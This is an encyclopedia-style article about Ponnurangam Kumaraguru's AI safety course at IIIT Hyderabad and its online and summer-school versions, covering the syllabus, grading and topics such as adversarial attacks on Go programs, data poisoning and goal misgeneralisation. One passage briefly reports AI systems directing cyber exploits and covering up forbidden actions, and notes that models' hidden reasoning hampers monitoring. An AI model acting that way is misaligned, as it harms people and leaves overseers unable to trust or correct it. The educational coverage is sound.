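# Responsible and Safe AI Systems: Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's course at IIIT Hyderabad

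## How the course began and how it is taught

Responsible & Safe AI Systems is a one-semester elective on the harms that artificial intelligence could cause and technical ways to prevent them. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a professor of computer science known as "PK", teaches it at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, India (IIIT Hyderabad). The course has the code CS7.405, carries four credits and is open to undergraduate, master's and PhD students from every programme on campus. It falls within AI safety, which covers present faults, such as toxic or biased output, and possible future ones, such as a highly capable system that its operators can no longer control. The earliest known edition ran in Spring 2024. Later versions for other audiences were a national online course, a summer school and a course for UFMG, a university in Brazil.

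IIIT Hyderabad marked its silver jubilee by launching an online master's programme in computer science with a specialisation in AI and machine learning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-H launches online AI, MI courses*. On campus, it also teaches subjects well outside computing, and the 127 courses in its *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2024* (2023) include earthquake engineering and nineteenth-century Russian literature. Besides Kumaraguru's course, the list has two others on AI and its effects on people, "AI and Human Rights" and "Values, Ethics and AI". Each runs for half a semester and carries two credits, which makes it half the size of Kumaraguru's.

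Most of the evidence about the campus course comes from syllabi, lists of electives and timetables that the institute issues in the weeks before a semester. They show how Kumaraguru planned to grade projects and whom he considered inviting to speak, but not whether those speakers came. Two short pages, one by a teaching assistant and one by Kumaraguru's research group, describe classes that had already taken place.

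### From phishing to AI safety

Kumaraguru came to the subject from computer security. He wrote his PhD thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on countering phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or money. That research contributed to a start-up, Wombat Security Technologies, which was acquired in March 2018 for $225 million, according to Precog's *PK's Bio*. Precog is the research group he founded and runs at IIIT Hyderabad. Much of its work has concerned social media, including false information on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp, accounts with manipulated follower counts, and the deaths of people taking selfies.

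His recent papers are about AI models, and several deal with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) deals with data that turns out to be harmful, and a 2025 paper does the same for models trained on graphs, or networks of linked items. Kumaraguru also helped create the WMDP benchmark (2024), which measures how much a model could help with malicious uses and comes with an unlearning method for reducing that danger. Another 2024 paper addresses bias and toxicity by altering a language model's internal representations, the numbers in which it encodes text. Another 2025 paper finds that when one language model supervises or grades another, similarity between the two can bias the judgement.

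By the spring of 2024, Kumaraguru was presenting this research under the same title as the course. In *Responsible & Safe AI Systems*, a talk on 24 May 2024 at a networking event for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme, Kumaraguru (2024) listed his current work as bias, machine unlearning, consistency, graph unlearning, and fairness and privacy. Consistency here most likely means whether a model gives compatible answers to the same question worded differently. His last slide gave the web address of a Precog teaching page on responsible AI.

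The first syllabus dates from December 2023, and every AI safety paper in the Precog biography appeared in 2024 or 2025. So Kumaraguru planned the course while the group was still finishing its first papers in the field, and teaching and research then developed together.

The biography describes Kumaraguru as president of ACM India, the Indian arm of the world's main society of computer scientists, and as a visiting scientist at the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government research funder. He is also adjunct faculty at IIT Madras, where his two co-teachers for the online course came from.

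### The editions

The best-supported start date for the course is Spring 2024. The syllabus of 6 December 2023 names Kumaraguru as the only teacher and gives the code CS7.405 in its opening list. The detailed entry has a row of X's in place of the code, which is consistent with the institute having only just approved the course. A teaching assistant's page, *Responsible and Safe AI systems*, confirms that the class took place and lists the work under "IIIT Hyderabad, 2024". Weaker evidence comes from a machine-generated summary of the first online lecture on the site BriefRead, in which Kumaraguru mentions having recently taught a full-credit course of this name and says that ChatGPT helped to brainstorm the title. The summary gets his initials wrong, so the ChatGPT story deserves some caution.

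Almost the only evidence for a Spring 2025 class is a timetable. IIIT Hyderabad's *Lecture timetable for the courses of Spring 2025* (2024), issued on 16 December 2024 and preserved on a college-directory site, puts the course in room H103 on Mondays and Thursdays, apparently from 3:35 to 5:00 PM. Courses that have been assigned a room and time are usually taught, but no student, assistant or project page yet confirms the 2025 class, as the assistant's page does for 2024.

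Spring 2026 is much better documented. The course appears in IIIT Hyderabad's *Syllabus for Courses of Spring 2026* (2025), dated 4 December 2025, and in its *Course offerings in 2025-26 Semester II (Spring)* (2025), which sets no limit on the number of students, although it caps some other electives at as few as 20 or 25. In May 2026, after the semester's teaching, Precog's *RSAI Course Materials* page linked to "Course Projects from Spring 2026 edition at IIIT Hyderabad". The projects show that the course was taught, so this edition is as certain as the first.

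There is no sign that the course was taught before 2024. The institute issued the first syllabus in December 2023, for teaching that began the following year. No course list for Spring 2027 was known by early December 2026, but that means little, since the institute dated its earlier syllabi 6 December and 4 December and a 2027 list would only just be due.

### Lectures, tutorials and reading

The course is listed at four hours a week, three of them lectures. IIIT Hyderabad writes a course's weekly load as hours of lectures, tutorials and practical work, in that order. The opening list of each syllabus gives 3-1-0 for this course, which makes the fourth hour a tutorial, but the detailed entry gives 3-0-1, which makes it a practical. This mismatch was there in 2024 and still there in 2026.

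The course plan has five modules, with tutorials in the first three. In two of those modules, the tutorials come with an assignment. Students implement attacks on AI models and defences against them, and later apply techniques for examining what goes on inside a model. These tutorials are practical work, so what they are called probably matters little to the students.

IIIT Hyderabad's *Lecture timetable for the courses of Spring 2026* (2025) lists the course on Mondays and Thursdays from 11:40 AM to 1:05 PM, a total of 170 minutes of lectures a week. Tutorials have one-hour slots on Wednesdays and Saturdays, which the timetable does not assign to particular courses. Students who also want to take Topics in Reinforcement Learning, an obvious companion course, have to choose between the two because they meet at the same time.

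The course carries four credits. First-year students in the institute's two-year master's degree in computer science take four courses of this size in the spring semester, 16 credits in total, so for them the course is a quarter of the term's work.

The course has no textbook. Students read research papers and blogs, and Kumaraguru promises to share slides, papers and reports during the semester. This choice is understandable, since a book printed in 2023 would have missed most of what students in 2026 needed to read about. Each year's syllabus fixes the topics but leaves the reading open, so two editions with the same outline could have assigned quite different papers. The rest of the teaching plan is conventional, with questions and discussion in class, further discussion on Microsoft Teams, and guest lectures.

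The entry requirements tightened somewhat between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 syllabus listed no prerequisites but recommended Statistical Methods in AI, Introduction to NLP (natural language processing) and Computer Vision. The first module also included tutorials reviewing deep learning and language and vision models, which gave students without that background some help in catching up. The 2026 syllabus listed nine courses in machine learning or language processing as "Preferred pre-requisites", any one of which was enough. It counted familiarity with PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks, as an added advantage.

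The 2026 entry states a preference, not a requirement, and IIIT Hyderabad kept both the old recommendation and the refresher tutorials in it. The new wording seems intended to warn students about what the assignments demand. Someone who has never trained a model could follow a lecture on how attackers fool one but would struggle to code such an attack.

### The teaching assistant

Kumaraguru is the only teacher named in the syllabi, but an assistant helped design the content of the 2024 edition of *Responsible and Safe AI systems*, ran several tutorials, and set and graded an assignment. In 2023, the same assistant had given tutorials on language-processing architectures in another IIIT Hyderabad course and graded its assignments, papers and projects. The assistant also took part that year in a workshop in Bangalore that introduced Indian professors and people from industry to language processing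 and deep learning.

The assistant's account is only three short sentences and does not divide the credit any further. But it shows that at least some of the planned tutorials and one assignment went ahead, which makes it the most direct evidence of what happened in the 2024 classroom.

### Grading and projects

Both syllabi print the same grading table, and both call it "only indicative":

| Component | Share of the grade |
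|---|---|
| Quizzes | 20% |
| Assignments and activities | 30% |
| Project | 30% |
| Project report, blog and video | 20% (12 + 4 + 4) |

Half of the grade depends on the project. The project itself is worth 30%, the written report 12%, and the blog post and video 4% each.

The table includes no final examination, unlike those of more traditional courses in the same catalogue. In Advanced Algorithms, the final examination counts for 30% and tests and quizzes for another 50%. In Robotics: Planning and Navigation, two examinations make up half the marks. Advances in Robotics & Control has a project, but it counts for only 20%. A student who tests well but builds little would do poorly in Kumaraguru's course. IIIT Hyderabad has other courses without examinations, mostly in the humanities.

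A second table in the syllabus also gives the project prominence. The institute asks every teacher to rate, from 1 to 3, how strongly each intended outcome of a course serves 16 general aims of its degree programmes. The fifth of the five outcomes for Kumaraguru's course is that students "conduct, develop, and practice the techniques needed to make AI systems safer" through the project, and it has the top rating on all 16 aims. Each of the other four is left blank for seven or eight aims. Teachers have to fill in these tables, so no single rating should be given much weight, but the overall pattern is consistent with the marks.

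Precog links to the students' Spring 2026 projects and, separately, to reports from "Previous Year (s)", but it gives no titles or summaries, so it is harder to tell what the students have built. The heading for the older reports doesn't give a year, so they could be from 2024, 2025 or both. A 2025 date on any of them would confirm that the 2025 edition took place.

The same page links to the 2026 projects and research streams of two outside programmes, SPAR and MATS, which match newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers who supervise them on a project. The syllabus covers career opportunities in safety research in both the first and last modules, and a finished course project would be natural to show when applying.

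### Guest lecturers

Near the end of the entry, both syllabi list eight people under the heading "Potential guest lectures". It is an ambitious list for a new elective:

- Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a neural network performs inside.
- Arun Jose, an independent researcher, has written on the alignment of language models, that is, on getting them to pursue the aims their developers intend.
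- Balaraman Ravindran, of IIT Madras, studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The syllabi print his name as "Ravi Balaraman".
- Daniel Paleka, listed as a PhD student at ETH Zurich, has looked for mistakes in very capable models by checking whether their answers contradict one another.
- Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR AI, is known for work on attacks that defeat Go programs of superhuman strength.
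- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has built widely used tests of what models can do and how easily they fail.
- Ethan Perez, of Anthropic, has used language models to search for harmful behaviour in other language models.
- Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon University, works on game theory and on cooperation between AI systems.

The choice fits the course plan, which includes both mechanistic interpretability and attacks on Go programs. It is unclear whether any of the eight spoke. Neither the assistant's page nor Precog's list of materials records any of them speaking in class, and the syllabi list them only as "potential". The 2026 list also has the same names and posts as the 2024 one, with Paleka still listed as a PhD student. Kumaraguru would probably have changed something if he had revised the list after real visits, so it seems to be a list of hopes from late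 2023 that stayed in the form when the institute reissued it.

Ravindran is the most likely exception. He teaches the online version with Kumaraguru and heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, where Kumaraguru was an associate faculty fellow, according to Precog's page for the online course. Their work together makes a guest lecture in Hyderabad plausible, but the shared online course is not evidence that he gave one.

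## What the syllabus covers and what it leaves out

The syllabus has five modules, starting with what AI can do now and ending with how governments might regulate it. Modules 2 and 3 are the technical core and include the programming assignments. IIIT Hyderabad's published plan lists topics but no papers. The two experiments described below, on Go programs and on a video game called CoinRun, illustrate topics on that list, but there is no record that Kumaraguru assigned either of them.

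The entry lists three earlier courses as inspiration: the alignment course from AI Safety Fundamentals, Introduction to ML Safety, and Princeton's COS 598 on AI safety. It links to them but doesn't specify which topics came from each, so they can be matched to modules only by subject. Module 4, which covers goal misgeneralisation and scalable oversight, is closest to an alignment course. Modules 2 and 3, on attacks and model internals, are closer to machine learning research and so to Introduction to ML Safety. The Princeton course's title is too broad to match to any one module.

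### Capabilities and risks

Module 1 covers the progress of AI over the last five to ten years and then its risks. The "imminent" risks are toxicity, bias, goal misspecification (rewarding a system for the wrong thing) and adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong). The long-term risks are misuse, misgeneralisation and "Rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks).

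That division made more sense in 2023 than it does now. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that AI systems have already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents are far from a rogue AGI, but they show that such behavior is no longer only a long-term worry.

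The module also has a tutorial on how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred.

### Adversarial robustness

Module 2 is about how models behave in the worst case, which can be very different from how they behave on average. It opens with "tail risks", meaning rare events with severe consequences, then covers attacks on image models, language models and Go programs.

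The basic mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier. This multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker who may change each input by at most ε, and who wants a lower score, reduces every input that has a positive weight and increases every input that has a negative one. All the small changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

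ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, a mean |w| of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier labels it "dog", although no input changed by more than 0.01.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if all the weights were equally large. So a model can handle noise well and still fail against an attacker. The attack also gets stronger as the number of inputs grows, with the same limit on each change.

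This explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that it extends to neural networks, because designers make these behave in a largely linear way to make training easier. Their attack calculates how the model's error depends on each input and moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%, though the network remained very confident in its mistakes. The attack and the defence take only a few lines of PyTorch, so they would suit the module's assignment well.

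#### The attack on Go programs

The syllabus item "Superhuman Go agents" almost certainly refers to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022). They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Gleave is also listed as a possible guest lecturer.

The researchers trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. An untrained adversary would lose every game against a superhuman opponent, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it up to stronger ones as it began to win.

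The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a deeper fault. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. Against the unpatched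 program examining ten million positions per move, it won 72% of 50 games.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo come from one specific weakness in KataGo's play. People can exploit that weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

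Defences have only partly worked. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

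| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of the ring. The second defence did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched little but only 4% when it searched more. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. But the defended programs did not generalise from the rings they had trained on to slightly different ones, which a human player would handle easily.

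KataGo is still very hard to beat with ordinary play. In July 2026, South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, took nearly five hours to win a game against it with a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The following month, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be hopeless, even when giving nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He didn't test this claim against a named program, so it is weak evidence that the fault persists.

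For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) finds that training against automated attackers steadily improves resistance to attacks held back for testing. But the attackers tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks. Tseng and colleagues also identified a lack of variety in training as one of the problems in Go.

The module's other main topic is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A trojan is a hidden behaviour, often planted this way, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ordinary tests can easily miss a trojan because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

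### Transparency

The syllabus uses "transparency" to mean methods that examine what happens inside a model. The most ambitious of them is mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues did a little of this with KataGo, comparing its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This roughly locates the fault but doesn't explain how KataGo misjudges the ring.

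In representation engineering, researchers look for the pattern of internal activity that goes with a whole concept, such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it to change what the model does. The Kumaraguru paper on reducing bias and toxicity by altering internal representations uses a similar idea. The module also covers probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a model's internal activity, and model editing, which changes particular facts or behaviours without retraining the whole model.

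The syllabus lists "Critiques of Transparency for AI Safety" alongside these methods. Since Kumaraguru planned the course, two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda (another possible guest lecturer) and others, describes the change as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress.

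Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are working better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

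Lindsey's other reasons are arguments for more interpretability. The easiest way to monitor a model is to read its output and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that continues, developers will depend more on reading a model's internal activity. The tools for this are improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results for a tool that identifies the concepts a model uses at intermediate steps of its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions of the tool.

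The main disagreement now is over how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe. Nanda thinks interpretability can demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). A tool that finds some dangerous patterns may miss others, so finding none is weak evidence of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

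The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, still hopes for something stronger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires in training and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no one has ever seen the model fail. If the plan worked, it would answer Nanda's objection, because a low estimate would be real evidence of safety. For now it is only a research plan, and Nanda's view is the safer guide to what existing tools can do.

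### Artificial general intelligence

Module 4 covers what AGI is, when it might arrive, and emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. It then discusses ways a capable system could go wrong, including goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an AI agent that received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

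An agent that had learned "get the coin" would have earned the same rewards in those levels as one that had learned "go right", so training did not favour the intended goal. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one in which it is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting but the first explanation still fits its behaviour better. An agent can meet this definition without wanting anything. The definition also does not identify which goal the agent has learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the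 wall, although further tests favoured "move right".

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. In a more complicated task, developers may not notice that the intended goal and a simpler substitute always occur together, so they may not know what to vary.

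The same study includes an experiment in which the agent earned rewards only for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, and the agent learned to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extras.

Instrumental convergence is the related but much broader idea that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. A capable system might therefore seek power or deceive people whatever its final aim. The CoinRun and key experiments support only the first step of the argument, that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They don't test instrumental convergence, because neither agent could plan to seek power or deceive people.

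The module ends with scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI on work they cannot easily check themselves. One approach is to have a second model look for errors in the first one's answer. Kumaraguru and co-authors found that similarity between two models can bias such judgements, which points to a weakness in this approach.

### Governance and careers

Module 5 covers the widest range of topics in the least detail. It includes misuse, technical tools for governance, job losses, the difficulty of designing and enforcing regulation, careers in safety research, and "Visions for a post-AGI society". It has no tutorial or assignment, and the syllabus lists no specific law or country. Students could learn why regulation is hard without studying any particular regulation closely.

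Precog's *Course Materials* page, online in May 2026, lists the first four modules under the same titles and has no fifth module. The page may belong to a version of the course for another audience, so it is not good evidence that Kumaraguru dropped governance from the campus course.

### The exclusion of fairness and privacy

Near the end of the entry, Kumaraguru explains how the course differs from others at the institute. It is about "potentially catastrophic harms from modern AI" and "will not cover fairness, privacy, inequity concerns", which Sujit Gujar's course Fairness, Privacy and Ethics already covers. Kumaraguru also distinguishes it from Values, Ethics and AI, which is about how designers should take human values into account, while his course is only about how to keep future AI from violating them.

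The first module doesn't fully follow this rule. It lists bias among the imminent risks and includes fairness in its overview of "Techniques covered in course." The exclusion note also gives toxicity as an example of a potentially catastrophic harm, which overstates the harm of most offensive output. But none of the other four modules has a topic on fairness or privacy, and neither of the planned assignments is about them. Students probably hear about fairness in the introduction and have to take Gujar's course to study it.

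This looks like a division of labour between teachers rather than a judgement that fairness matters less. Kumaraguru was himself working on fairness and privacy in 2024, and the online course covers fairness. The arrangement avoids duplication and leaves room for subjects that no other course on the list covered in the same depth.

It also has a drawback, because the two fields share technical problems. The CoinRun agent learned a shortcut that worked in training and failed elsewhere. A hiring model that learns to use an applicant's postcode as a substitute for ability has a similar fault, which harms particular groups of people. A student who took only Kumaraguru's course could learn thoroughly how models pick up such shortcuts without ever studying this kind of harm, which is one of the most common consequences.

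Machine unlearning, one of Kumaraguru's main research areas, is also missing from the topic list. The closest topic is model editing, and he may well have taught unlearning under that heading.

### The 2024 and 2026 texts

The 2026 syllabus has the same five modules as the 2024 one, with the same topics in the same order. It still excludes fairness and privacy. The only substantive changes are to the course code and the prerequisites.

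The clearest sign of the syllabus's age is a tutorial called "Boosting Productivity with ChatGPT/Bard". Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, during the first edition of the course, but the text issued in December 2025 still used the old name. Kumaraguru knew of the change, since the description of the online course refers to Gemini.

The unchanged official description is poor evidence that Kumaraguru taught the same material in 2026 as in 2024. A description can lag well behind the lectures, and "Adversarial Attacks" could mean altered photographs in one year and attacks on AI assistants in another.

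For the same reason, a topic missing from the document may still have been taught. Neither text mentions AI agents that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, or the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, both of which had become central to safety work by late 2026. A class that spring would have found it hard to avoid discussing agents.

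## Versions for other audiences: the online course, the summer school and UFMG

### The online course

Most people who have studied Kumaraguru's material have probably done so online. From 22 July to 11 October 2024, he taught a 12-week course of the same name with Balaraman Ravindran and Arun Rajkumar of IIT Madras on NPTEL, India's publicly funded programme of free online university courses. According to NPTEL, 11,880 learners enrolled and 5,114 registered for the optional exam. That 43% is a high share for a course anyone could join for free, though some of those who registered will have missed the exam or failed it.

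Many of them probably wanted credit towards a degree, since Indian colleges can accept NPTEL courses as electives. For example, the Siddaganga Institute of Technology in Karnataka suggests ten NPTEL courses as professional electives for its final-year students of AI and machine learning in its *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026). The list includes Responsible and Safe AI Systems, Ethical Hacking, Large Language Models, and Privacy and Security in Online Social Media, which is another of Kumaraguru's NPTEL courses.

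The online course was for anyone interested in AI, including people working in industry. A previous course in machine learning was helpful but not required. The course page lists TCS, Wipro, Microsoft, Infosys, Amazon and Uber under "Industry support", which seems to mean only that such companies "will be interested" in the subject, not that they sponsored the course.

Ravindran heads IIT Madras's department of data science and AI as well as its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). Rajkumar is an assistant professor in the computer science and engineering department there, and before that he spent three years at Xerox's research centre in Bangalore. His PhD was on ranking from pairwise comparisons, a problem that also arises in RLHF, where developers have to turn thousands of people's choices into a score for each answer. The usual method assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with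 probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Developers then look for the scores that best fit the choices people made. Rajkumar was well placed to teach this, although the weekly plan has no session on RLHF and doesn't show which of the three teachers took which week.

### The twelve weeks

The plan groups the weeks in pairs. Much of the first four weeks comes straight from the campus syllabus, and most of the additions come later.

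| Weeks | Shared with the campus course | Added online |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Progress in AI, its risks, a review of deep learning, adversarial attacks | Principles of responsible AI |
| 3–4 | Data poisoning, mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering, model editing | Explainability |
| 5–6 | | Privacy and fairness |
| 7–8 | AGI, power-seeking and deception | Measurement tools; Indian, EU and US regulation |
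| 9–10 | Policy issues | AI in law, health care and education |
| 11–12 | | Panels, a fireside chat, a discussion of research papers |

To make room, the teachers planned to cover most of the first three campus modules in four weeks, and they left scalable oversight, emergent capabilities and careers in safety research out of the online plan. The "principles" in the first fortnight include accountability, human-centred values, and inclusive and sustainable development. They are close to the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

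The two weeks on privacy and fairness are the biggest departure from the campus course, which leaves both to another teacher. The plan gives no detail on them, but measuring bias comes up again in weeks 7 and 8. CeRAI's *Responsible Computing* gives the example of an American tool for predicting reoffending that discriminated against black defendants. Bias in such a tool is hard to measure because whether the tool counts as fair can depend on the measure used.

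Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, the label is right 80% of the time and the tool catches 80% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%, so a person who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A. Better programming can't fully remove this problem, because as long as the groups reoffend at different rates, a useful tool that raises any false alarms can't treat them equally on all three measures. The dispute over COMPAS, the best-known American tool of this kind, was largely about this conflict, with critics comparing false alarms and the company that made it comparing how often the label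 was right.

The plan for weeks 7 and 8 also lists LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, three methods for explaining a single decision by a model. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the original only near that input.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. If a lending model scores an applicant 50 with no information, 70 with only income, 60 with only the postcode, and 90 with both, then income adds 20 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average, 25. The postcode adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. Together they account for the whole rise from 50 to 90. An auditor would look closely at the postcode's 15 points because a postcode can stand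 in for caste or religion, although SHAP values don't show whether using it is fair.

The campus syllabus names no specific law, but the online plan lists India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the EU AI Act and a "US presidential declaration", presumably President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Indian act and the General Data Protection Regulation govern what organisations may do with personal data, whatever software they use. The AI Act regulates AI itself, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. It came into force on 1 August 2024, in the second week of the course. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so the teachers would have needed to update that part for a later run.

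The plan gives two weeks in total to these laws, the measurement tools and all its material on AGI, including when AGI might arrive. That is very little time for any of them. Weeks 9 and 10 are also crowded, covering law, health care, education, "a few other domains" and policy.

The plan set aside the last two weeks for panels with people from industry, universities and "government (possibly)", a fireside chat with "eminent personalities", and a recorded discussion of research papers. It lists no guests, and its wording suggests that the teachers hadn't booked anyone yet. It is unclear who took part.

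### Certificates and the 2025 run

The lectures and assignments were free. Anyone who wanted a certificate had to pay 1,000 rupees (about $12) and sit a supervised exam in person, planned for 2 November 2024. The final score out of 100 was

0.25 × (average of the best 8 of 12 assignments) + 0.75 × (exam mark)

A student also needed at least 40% on each part, which meant 10 of the 25 points for assignments and 30 of the 75 for the exam. Someone who averaged 80 on assignments and got 60 in the exam would earn a certificate with a total of 20 + 45 = 65. Someone with perfect assignments and 38 in the exam would total 25 + 28.5 = 53.5 but not earn a certificate, because 28.5 is below 30. A student with 40 on both parts would pass with a total of 40.

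The exam minimum makes sense when students do the assignments at home and nobody can be sure who did the work. Because only the best eight assignments count, a student could skip four without losing a mark.

The campus course gives half its marks for a project and has no final exam. That would hardly have been possible online, because two teaching assistants could not have read thousands of project reports. Precog's site for the online course lists them as Bhaskara Hanuma Vedula and Karuna K Chandra.

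NPTEL ran the course again from July to October 2025 under the code noc25-cs118, as an official course certificate confirms. It again lasted 12 weeks, with marks split 25 to 75. NPTEL recommended that colleges give it three or four credits, compared with three on the 2024 page. Enrolment figures for 2025 are missing, and there is no sign of a 2026 run, although SIT still had the course on its 2026 list.

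### The summer school

IIT Madras hosted a summer school on the same subject for ACM India seven weeks before the online course began. CeRAI's *ACM India Summer School on Responsible & Safe AI* (2024) gives the dates as 2 to 15 June 2024. Students had to apply by 10 April, and those selected paid a fee and stayed on campus.

The summer school was for students "eager to conduct advanced research", according to Precog (2024), in areas such as consistency, unlearning, transparency, interpretability, bias mitigation and ethical decision-making. These areas are close to the research Kumaraguru described in his talk on 24 May, nine days before the students arrived. The campus syllabus has no topic on unlearning, so the summer school was probably a better introduction to his group's research than the campus course.

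The advertisement for the online course repeats much of the summer school's description almost word for word, including the topics "fairness in machine (un)learning" and consistency. But the online course's weekly plan has no session on unlearning or consistency. Kumaraguru may have reused the summer school's text.

Precog said that the speakers would come from universities and industry but marked the list as tentative, and there is no record of who spoke. The school almost certainly went ahead, since the organisers sent out reading on 16 May and accommodation details on 29 May, four days before it was due to begin. WSAI, IIT Madras's school of data science and AI, lists both the summer school and the online course among its own offerings on its *Education* page.

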